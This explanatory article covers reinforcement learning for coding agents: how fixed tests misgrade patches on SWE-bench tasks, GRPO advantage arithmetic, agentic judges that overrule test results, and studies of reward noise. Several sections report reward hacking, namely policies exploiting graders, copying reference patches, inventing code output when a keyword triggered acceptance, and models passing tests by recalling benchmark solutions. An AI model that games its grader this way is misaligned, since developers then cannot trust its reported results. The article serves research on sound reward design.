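# Agentic judges that overrule test-based rewards in reinforcement learning for coding

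## How tests reward a coding agent, and what it means to overrule them

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the output, and eventually submits a change to the code. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is usually a fixed set of software tests. An attempt that passes all of them gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0.

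Tests take little compute and can be run in bulk, but their results are sometimes wrong. A working fix can fail because its error message differs by a few words from the original programmer's, and a broken fix can pass because nobody wrote a test for the part that broke. One remedy is an agentic judge, a second language model that explores the code, runs it, and may replace the test result with its own judgment. This helps only if the judge is right more often than the tests when the two disagree, and if that remains true while training rewards the coding agent for persuading the judge.

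The model being trained is called the *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. On the tasks below, each rollout ends in a patch, a set of line-by-line edits to files.

### One task, from merged change to reward

Most training tasks drawn from real projects follow a format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of problems from open-source projects on GitHub. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 such tasks for training, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). One task from their audit is short enough to follow from start to finish.

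Moto is a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so programmers can test their software without using the real ones. Someone reported in a GitHub issue (a public bug report or request) that moto raised no error when a program tried to remove a permission that did not exist, whereas Amazon's service raises a ResourceNotFoundException. A contributor submitted a fix and tests in a pull request (a proposed code change), and the maintainers merged it.

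Turning a merged change into a training task is mostly mechanical. A script puts edits to files with "test" or a similar word in the path into the test patch, and the rest into the *reference patch*, or gold patch. It then returns the repository to its state before the change, which brings the bug back. Training pipelines such as the one in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on rewards for coding agents, keep this earlier state in a container, a sealed environment with the right dependencies that a server can start afresh for every rollout.

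Next the pipeline runs the tests twice, once on the old code and once with the reference patch applied. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new are *fail-to-pass* tests, which check the behaviour that the issue asked for. Tests that pass both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. Jimenez and colleagues removed every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. They also removed tasks whose tests call functions introduced by the fix, since a solver would be unlikely to guess the names. They kept 2,294 of about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and only one fail-to-pass test, so whether a rollout counts as solving the problem often depends on a single test.

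For many collections, this double run is also the only check on the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that it shows the reward can be earned, because one known fix earns it. The run doesn't test whether other correct fixes would pass or wrong ones would fail.

The policy receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests or the reference patch. In SWE-bench tasks, the issue text averages about 195 words, and there are some 3,000 files to search. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented example of such training, gave its policy a command line, a file editor and a submit command, with up to 150 turns per rollout. It blocked `git log` and `git show`, which might have led the policy to the published solution in the project's history. The policy may write and run its own tests as it works. When it submits, the software records its edits as a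 patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository, and runs the hidden tests there.

Write p for the patch, F for the fail-to-pass tests and P for the pass-to-pass tests. The *test-based reward* is then

R(p) = 1 if every test in F and every test in P passes on the code with patch p, and R(p) = 0 otherwise.

The agent gets no partial credit, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests receives the same reward as an empty one. Jimenez and colleagues count a test that reports no result as a failure.

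In the moto task, the formula wrongly gives 0 to a patch that raises the right error with different wording. The fail-to-pass test requires an exact message that does not appear in the issue, "No policy is associated with the given resource." Zhang and colleagues had a nine-billion-parameter model attempt the task eight times, and it failed every time. After they added one requirement containing the message to the issue, the model passed seven times out of eight.

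The formula can also give the wrong reward for reasons unrelated to what the tests check. Early in Song and colleagues' training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of budget before submitting anything and so earned 0, although 24.3% of those unfinished rollouts had solved the issue. The researchers therefore graded whatever code such a rollout left behind and gave it half the normal reward if it passed. They also excluded rollouts whose container failed to start from the update.

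### From rewards to updates: GRPO

A lone 0 or 1 means little without some idea of how hard the task was. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), supplies that idea by grading on a curve. The policy attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of its group. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward it should expect. GRPO does without that network. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

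A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the text that the policy wrote in that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The whole rollout shares one number, so a careful diagnosis and a pointless detour in the same successful rollout get equal credit. Other terms in the algorithm limit how far one update can move the policy.

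Suppose that two of eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one had passed, its advantage would be about +2.65, because rarer successes get more weight. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. The original moto task, which had no passes in eight attempts, would have been such a case.

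Groups tend to be smaller when each attempt takes more compute. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers for each mathematics question, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran 8 rollouts per repository task and Song and colleagues ran 4, each limited to 90 minutes. Some teams also don't divide by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome, but omitting the division gives less weight to tasks on which a few attempts succeed and most fail, and those tasks may be instructive. Song and colleagues omit it and compare each reward with the mean of the other rollouts in the group.

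*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics and code, such as running a program against predefined test cases. It avoided neural reward models, which are networks that score answers, because DeepSeek had found that in large-scale training they were prone to *reward hacking*, in which a policy obtains reward by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. *CodeMidas* (2026) still trains coding agents with GRPO on test results, with no learned grader in the reward.

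A judge that can overrule the tests gives a language model a role in setting the reward, which DeepSeek had avoided. DeepSeek's experience doesn't settle whether an agentic judge would work, because such a judge can run the code before it decides and a scoring network cannot. But it does mean that anyone who proposes a judge should have to show that it works.

### Four ways a grade can turn out

Zhang and colleagues count a patch as correct if it resolves the problem as the task describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. Both correct and incorrect patches can pass or fail the tests, which gives four cases.

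| | Tests pass (reward 1) | Tests fail (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | Deserved reward | False rejection (false negative) |
| Incorrect solution | False acceptance (false positive) | Deserved failure |

A *false rejection* is a correct solution that the grader marks as failed, like a moto patch that raises the right error but words the message differently than the test expects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a starker case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the argument is deprecated, using wording that came from a discussion on the pull request. A policy that made the argument work, which is the natural fix, would fail.

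A *false acceptance* is an incorrect solution that the grader marks as passed. On a task from pandas, a data-analysis library, a patch passed every test Zhang and colleagues had but ignored an option named `into`. They exposed the fault with a *counterexample*, a legal input on which a program demonstrably gives a wrong result. Of the tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes, and about a quarter of passing patches were wrong.

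The table classifies finished code, not how the policy obtained it. A policy with internet access might find the reference patch and copy it. *The Verification Horizon* treats this kind of reward hacking as a special case of false acceptance, even though the copied code may be flawless. A judge that looks only at the final patch would have no reason to reject it.

### What an override changes

An *override* replaces the test result with a judge's verdict when the training program computes the reward. Let T be the test result and J the judge's verdict, each either 0 or 1. The reward is J if the two disagree and the rules of the training run permit an override. Otherwise, it is T.

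A *single-call judge* is a language model that reads a fixed packet of text once, such as the issue, the patch and a test log, and returns a verdict. An *agentic judge* first gathers its own evidence with tools, for example by reading files and running code. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) argues that this difference matters when the packet lacks the decisive fact. How a patch behaves when it runs is often both decisive and missing from the packet.

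The test result determines which column of the table a rollout falls in, but the judge has to work out the row, which is whether the solution is actually correct. *Overruling a failure* changes the reward from 0 to 1, which repairs a false rejection if the solution is correct and creates a false acceptance if it is not. *Overruling a pass* changes the reward from 1 to 0, which removes a false acceptance if the solution is incorrect and creates a false rejection if it is correct.

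One sound counterexample is enough to overturn a pass. Overturning a failure takes more evidence, because the judge must conclude both that the failing test required something the task never stated and that the patch has no other fault. Zhang and colleagues faced the same asymmetry in their audit. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if an executed script exposed it. For a suspect test, they could run an alternative fix and confirm that it failed the test, but they still relied on a language model's opinion about whether that fix was a reasonable reading of the issue.

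Overruling also differs from cleaning up the tasks. The Qwen team uses an agentic judge to discard tasks with unclear instructions or poorly matched tests before training starts, but that judge doesn't affect the grades of individual rollouts. Zhang and colleagues repaired the moto task by completing its description. An override leaves the task and its tests alone and changes the grade of one rollout at a time. It can therefore catch a flaw that nobody spotted beforehand, but it requires running the judge during training.

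Under GRPO, overruling one rollout's test result also changes the advantages of the other rollouts in its group. If the judge overrules one failure in the group where two of eight rollouts passed, the mean reward rises to 0.375. The overruled rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while the advantages of the two that had passed fall from +1.73 to +1.29 and those of the five remaining failures fall from −0.58 to −0.77. In a group where all eight failed, the tests alone provide no training signal. Overruling one failure gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, so the policy shifts towards it based entirely on the judge's decision.

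## Why fixed tests reject correct solutions

An override can only help when the test result is wrong. Tests reject correct solutions in large part because they are used for a purpose they weren't written for. A programmer who adds tests to a pull request already has a fix, and writes the tests to show reviewers that it works and to protect it against later edits. For that purpose, a test can safely call a helper function by the name the programmer has just given it, or check the exact wording of a new message. But when a script reuses the tests to grade someone else's fix, they can reject a correct solution that uses a different name or wording. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, also explains that developers wrote these tests to validate one specific change, not to define what any working solution must do.

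The task text adds to the problem because it usually contains only the first post of a longer conversation. The policy never sees the later comments, where reporters supply missing details when a maintainer asks and reviewers settle names and messages. For *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) manually compared the issue, discussion and pull request for each of 500 tasks. In 12 tasks, the reporter had added details to the discussion that were missing from the original post. In another six, the pull request addressed a problem that came up only during the discussion.

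### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a set of 500 tasks from the original SWE-bench that left out unfair ones. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. A severe label from a single developer was enough to remove a task, so these figures probably overstate the problem. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in all and drew the 500 from the rest.

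By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task separately, and an additional team checked every flaw that any of them flagged.

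The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks. These flaws, in the tests or the description, made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. OpenAI divided them as follows:

- 35.5% of the audited tasks had *narrow tests*, which demand an implementation detail the task never stated.
- 18.8% had *wide tests*, which check behaviour the description did not ask for.
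- 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% rate applies to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and tests that reject correct work are one cause of such failures. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, but the audit did not examine the other 362 tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task text and the test changes, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the fail-to-pass tests. They flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both models answered no. On separate tasks with known answers, the same pair had caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those without. Those tasks were clear cases, however, and nobody has measured how the pair does on borderline ones.

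The share of tasks flagged depends heavily on which tasks are sampled. The pair flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions solved, but 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved.

The models were instructed to flag a task if they could describe one reasonable fix that the tests would reject, even if most developers would have done what the tests require. A flagged task may therefore still accept most correct fixes. Wang, Xu and He used a stricter standard and found a lower figure, with mismatches between the pull request and the issue in 13.6% of the tasks. They called an issue incomplete only if a maintainer had also asked for the missing information. The 13.6% includes mismatches that have nothing to do with strict tests, such as pull requests that introduced new bugs.

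### Two tasks on which correct fixes fail

OpenAI uses pylint-4551 to illustrate a narrow test. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for an example class.

In the GitHub thread *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, the fix grew beyond that request. Commenters pointed out that the type hint in the example was wrong, and the merged change also marks an attribute as optional when its default value suggests it. The contributor moved the code that finds type hints into reusable functions in a shared file, `utils.py`, and wrote unit tests for them. The test file imports one of these functions, `get_annotation`, by name, although that name never appears in the issue.

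Suppose a policy reads the type hints inside the existing diagram code instead. Its diagrams could be exactly what the user wanted. But the test file imports `get_annotation`, which the policy's code doesn't define, so loading the file causes an import error. The old code lacks the function too, so every test in the file counts as fail-to-pass, including any unrelated to type hints. The policy gets a reward of 0, even though none of the tests in that file ran on its code.

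Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks whose tests call functions that the fix introduced. Their filter missed this task, and so did the developers who later screened SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's example of a wide test, sympy-18199, comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The task describes one bug, in which the function leaves out the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0 because 17 × 17 is a multiple of 17.

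A short check for this case fixes the problem the task describes. But the pull request closed three issues at once, and its summary lists support for composite (non-prime) values of p. That support takes more than a short check, because an equation such as x² = 0 mod 4 has two solutions, 0 and 2. The task description covers only the last of the three issues, but the tests cover all of them. OpenAI reports that models often implement the described fix correctly and then fail on the other two issues. Wang, Xu and He found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the pull request resolved several issues but the task text described only one.

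One could blame either the tests or the task description for this. The SymPy task, for example, would be fair if its description listed all three issues. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and judged about 30% of its tasks broken. It renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts", which places the fault for the latter in the description. It also added categories for low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, and misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

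In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4661, the test contradicts the issue report. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the reporter wanted pylint to stop storing data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the system's cache directory. None of the 30 best submissions passed the test. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen it to accept other sensible locations, all 30 failed patches they regraded passed, including one that used the location the reporter had named.

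Other strict tests check smaller details. In django-11790, a login form in the web framework Django had lost the HTML attribute that limits username length. The test requires the limit to be the number 255. One patch failed because it stored the limit as the text "255", as Django does elsewhere, even though it produced the same HTML.

### Passing a narrow test from memory

Some models pass narrow tests, but not always because they worked out what the tests require. Another Django task, django-14725, concerns model formsets, which put several forms for editing database records on one page. In the ticket for this task, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham points out that developers had no reliable way to make an "edit only" page, because a visitor could still add records by sending extra data. The ticket does not name a parameter for preventing this, but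 the tests require one called `edit_only`.

A developer might guess that name from the wording of the ticket, but it was not the only sensible choice. Rav (2016) had proposed an option called `can_create` in a message to Django's developers under the same title. A complete fix that used that option would do what Graham wanted and still fail the tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed. In the reasoning OpenAI published, the model recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2, inferred that the repository dated from just before then, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, including this one.

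To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the reference patch or specific details of it for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one patch word for word.

Two equally good fixes can earn different rewards because only one of the models has seen the original change. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the rest. The agents that solved flagged tasks must have guessed the unstated details, inferred them from the repository or remembered them from training, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributed.

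### Wrong patches that pass

Tests that fit one change too closely can also check too little. A developer who knows how the fix works may test the case that was broken but not the mistakes someone else might make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from django-10973. The task was to have Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The tests only try passwords that are already text, so 25 submitted patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail when the password is a number.

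Yu and colleagues extended the tests in SWE-bench Verified by first having a language model write tests for code that the change affected but the existing tests didn't reach. Then they had it write subtly wrong patches that passed the tests, along with further tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new ones. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

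The 2,184 rejections are a reliable count of wrong patches only if the new tests are sound. Yu and colleagues inspected these tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded behaviour specific to the reference patch. They corrected them before arriving at the figure above. Excluding the 53 tasks altogether lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of the total. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests. It does not measure how many correct patches those tests would reject.

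An earlier study found a somewhat lower error rate. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request modified. When they ran each project's full set of tests on patches from three coding agents, 7.8% of the previously passing patches failed. This part of the problem is easy to fix by running all the tests.

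They then had a language model write tests that the reference patch passes and the agent's patch fails, or the reverse. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of passing patches. Because a patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct, the researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues' figure for SWE-Gym is higher, at about a quarter, but it comes from different tasks and a different policy.

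These rates describe patches by agents that were trying to solve the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested how many tasks would accept a deliberately incorrect patch. A language model wrote the patches, and at least one passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the model had one attempt per task and passed 4 of 16. The samples are small, and all 14 vulnerable SWE-bench tasks came from two projects. Still, the R2E-Gym result suggests that the weakness extends to tasks that people use for training.

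### Why better tests help only in part

Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but each new test can also reject a correct one. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. It collected 82,579 patches that coding agents wrote for 619 tasks, and had 12 combinations of model and agent software write tests for those tasks. A good set of tests should fail on the old code, pass with the reference patch, accept every other correct patch, and reject every wrong one.

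GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches, more than any other model's, but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. They met all the conditions on just 9.2% of the tasks, and no other model did better. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected fewer wrong patches (74.1%) and accepted more correct ones (76.5%), but met all the conditions on only 5.5% of tasks.

Lu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, so a new test could score lower in these results for disagreeing with a faulty official test. They had removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too specific, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

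One task from Caddy, a web server, was to add a setting that accepts several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't require. The issue doesn't specify either behavior. Test writers have to decide such questions in advance, and even carefully written tests will fail a policy that decides them differently.

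Loosening strict tests can let wrong patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the tests of their flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. That figure is an upper limit on the share that were correct, since the looser tests may have accepted some wrong patches. For example, the new test for pylint-4661 would accept data stored in `/tmp/pylint`, though nothing in the issue supports that location.

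For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. 29% of the failed patches then passed, most of them on just five tasks. The researchers checked a few patches for each of the five and found that on four tasks, the patches fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the original tests had rightly covered. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests were too strict, but repairing tests can also replace false rejections with false acceptances.

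Tests that a model writes can also be wrong. When Rajan used a model to strengthen weak test suites, 65 of 105 new tests failed on the reference patch. One of them checked that a function turns HTML codes back into ordinary characters, when the function does the reverse. A second model, which read the tests without running them, had approved suites containing such mistakes. Rajan caught them by first running each test on the reference patch, and with repeated attempts the procedure repaired 9 of 11 weak tasks. However, this check would miss the problem with the `get_annotation` test, because that test would pass on the reference patch.

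### Few issues come with tests

A developer could instead throw out every doubtful task, much as the Qwen team's filter does before training, but real issues that come with tests are already scarce. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted them in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, which proposes a model that judges patches without running them. They started with Python projects on GitHub that had at least 500 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and left out those in SWE-bench Verified. This gave 11,854 projects with 610,804 pull requests.

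They kept pull requests that changed between one and five files, all of them Python, and whose issue had a description of reasonable length in plain text. Of the 364,628 that remained, 102,494 included changes to tests. That is 28.11%. (One sentence in the paper gives this as the share without tests, but the counts in its appendix show that it is the share with them.)

Even 28.11% overstates how many issues have usable tests. Xu and colleagues checked only that a pull request changed some tests, not that any of them is a fail-to-pass test or that the project still installs and runs. They also looked only at popular projects, and they expect test coverage to be worse in less actively maintained ones. They cite an estimate that setting up a working environment for a single issue takes a person about seven minutes, even with a language model's help. The datasets available when they wrote held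 fewer than 5,000 real issues with runnable tests, so a developer who discards a flawed task can't easily replace it.

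## What wrong rewards do to training

Because sound replacement tasks are scarce, a developer may train on flawed tests in the hope that the errors average out. Whether they do depends largely on which solutions the tests misgrade. Random errors mostly just slow learning, because correct solutions still get higher rewards than incorrect ones on average. But if the grader consistently misgrades a certain kind of solution, the policy may learn something other than the task, or nothing at all.

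### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a grader rejects a correct rollout with probability α and accepts an incorrect one with probability β, regardless of what the code looks like. A correct rollout then earns 1 − α on average and an incorrect one earns β, so the gap between them is

(1 − α) − β = 1 − α − β

A perfect grader gives a gap of 1. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.6, but correct work still earns more on average than incorrect work. The gap becomes negative only if α + β exceeds 1, and in that case reversing all the grader's verdicts would improve it.

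Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under GRPO with large groups, the expected difference in advantage between correct and incorrect rollouts is (1 − α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If half the rollouts are correct, the error rates above reduce this difference from 2 to about 1.2. Their model predicts that as long as the difference is positive, incorrect rollouts eventually disappear, and noise affects only how long that takes.

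The prediction was tested by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems while flipping test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs per setting.

| False rejection rate α | False acceptance rate β | Gap 1 − α − β | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
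| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The policy improved when the gap was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative. But the size of the gap didn't fully determine the result. Of two settings with the same gap of 0.3, the one with false acceptances did more harm than the one with false rejections. One likely reason is that the policy was mostly wrong at the start. If the grader makes only false rejections, every rewarded rollout is correct. If it accepts every correct rollout and 70% of incorrect ones, and the policy is right 12.8% of the time, only about 17% of rewarded rollouts are correct. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

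### Narrow tests penalise the same solutions every time

The derivation treats all correct rollouts alike, but narrow tests reject only some of them. In the pylint task, a correct patch without a function called `get_annotation` fails every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *systematic* if it depends on the task and the output, as this one does, and *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is correct.

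Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at such a task. Four are correct, but only one happens to use the name that the tests require. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33.

| Rollouts | Advantage from the tests | Advantage with the three rejected solutions restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, expected name | +2.65 | +1 |
| 3 correct, other names | −0.38 | +1 |
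| 4 incorrect | −0.38 | −1 |

In this group α is 0.75 and β is 0, so the gap in reward is 0.25, or about 0.76 after dividing by the standard deviation. This is the difference between the average advantage of the correct rollouts (+0.38) and that of the incorrect ones (−0.38). The update still favours correct work on average, but only because of one rollout. The other three correct solutions get the same penalty as the wrong ones. Sampling more rollouts doesn't fix this, because the same solutions will fail again.

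If no rollout uses the expected name, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task. This can happen often even to a capable policy. A policy that solves the task half the time and uses the expected name in a quarter of its correct solutions has a 34% chance of getting eight zeros. If it uses the name in only 1% of its correct solutions, the chance is 96%.

When a rollout happens to use the name the test expects, the policy learns to prefer that name over equally good ones. In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO tends to settle on a single correct approach even with perfect rewards, usually the one that was most common at the start. A narrow test makes it settle on the original programmer's approach instead. The next task will have different unstated names, so there is little reason to expect this preference to carry over.

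### What policies learn from systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They trained the models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

False rejections mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting marker, the models stopped using the marker and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect grader. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

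A policy would have more trouble adapting to narrow tests than learning to avoid English. The rule against English applied to every problem, but the function name that a narrow test requires changes from task to task and is never shown to the policy. Egashira and colleagues mention a closer parallel to narrow tests, a grader that rejects everything from one subject area. The policy then gets no useful signal in that area, however long it trains.

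False acceptances had more varied effects. In one experiment, any answer containing the word "Certainly" passed. The policy began its answers with the word and still did most of the sums correctly, but it had little left to learn from once nearly every answer passed. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and made up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, reports a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader.

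The grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. A grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side, the grader was more accurate at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors seem to have pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

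With the perfect grader on every tenth update, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required the perfect grader on every second update. Even then, the policy usually kept producing whatever had triggered the false acceptances and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Why studies disagree about how much noise is tolerable

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that training tolerates a great deal of reward noise. They reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model still scored 72.02% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when trained with clean rewards. Other studies found large drops in performance from reward errors that seem no more frequent.

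Noise that reverses the rewards of a whole group affects training differently from noise that reverses the rewards of single rollouts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) points out that reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, so at 10% noise the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Reversing a single rollout's reward instead changes how that rollout ranks against the others in its group.

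They compared reversing rewards for whole groups of rollouts with reversing them for individual rollouts on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. Qwen3 8B reached a best average score of 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with rewards reversed in 10% of groups, and 0.864 with rewards reversed for 10% of individual rollouts, though they ran the last setting only twice. When they reversed whole groups, scores late in training were only about two points lower than with clean rewards, even at 30% noise, but the confidence intervals include larger drops.

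Plesner and colleagues also drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up, so a solution that failed once would probably pass later. Errors in an answer key stay the same each time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier training data with supposedly 100% wrong answers included correct ones. After they removed these, models trained on the wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data. In a task of turning questions into database queries, real annotation mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Narrow tests are more like these persistent errors than random flips.

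More computation may not make up for noise either. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that it should, but *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted even with many more rollouts per problem, in experiments with two small Qwen models on school mathematics. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as test results.) Training settings could explain some results of this kind. Many developers penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, and the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* shows that noise then lowers the final accuracy, because it weakens the reward while the penalty stays the same.

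The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, while Qwen tolerated 40%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, and Llama behaved more like Qwen after the researchers gave it further mathematical training.

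Some results with Qwen may also reflect memorisation. In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards. In another, it could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems when shown only the first 60% of their text. This is a weakness of the wider evidence too, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

### Errors from real tests and judges

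Most of these experiments used artificial errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead compared two existing sets of tests for the same 250 MBPP tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and the extended set about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in five pairs of runs, with only the tests differing within each pair.

Rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extended ones, but the resulting models scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks, with an upper limit of 0.75 points. The original tests still sometimes misdirected an entire update. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing rollout, every rollout that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because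 of problems such as faults in the extended tests or time limits.

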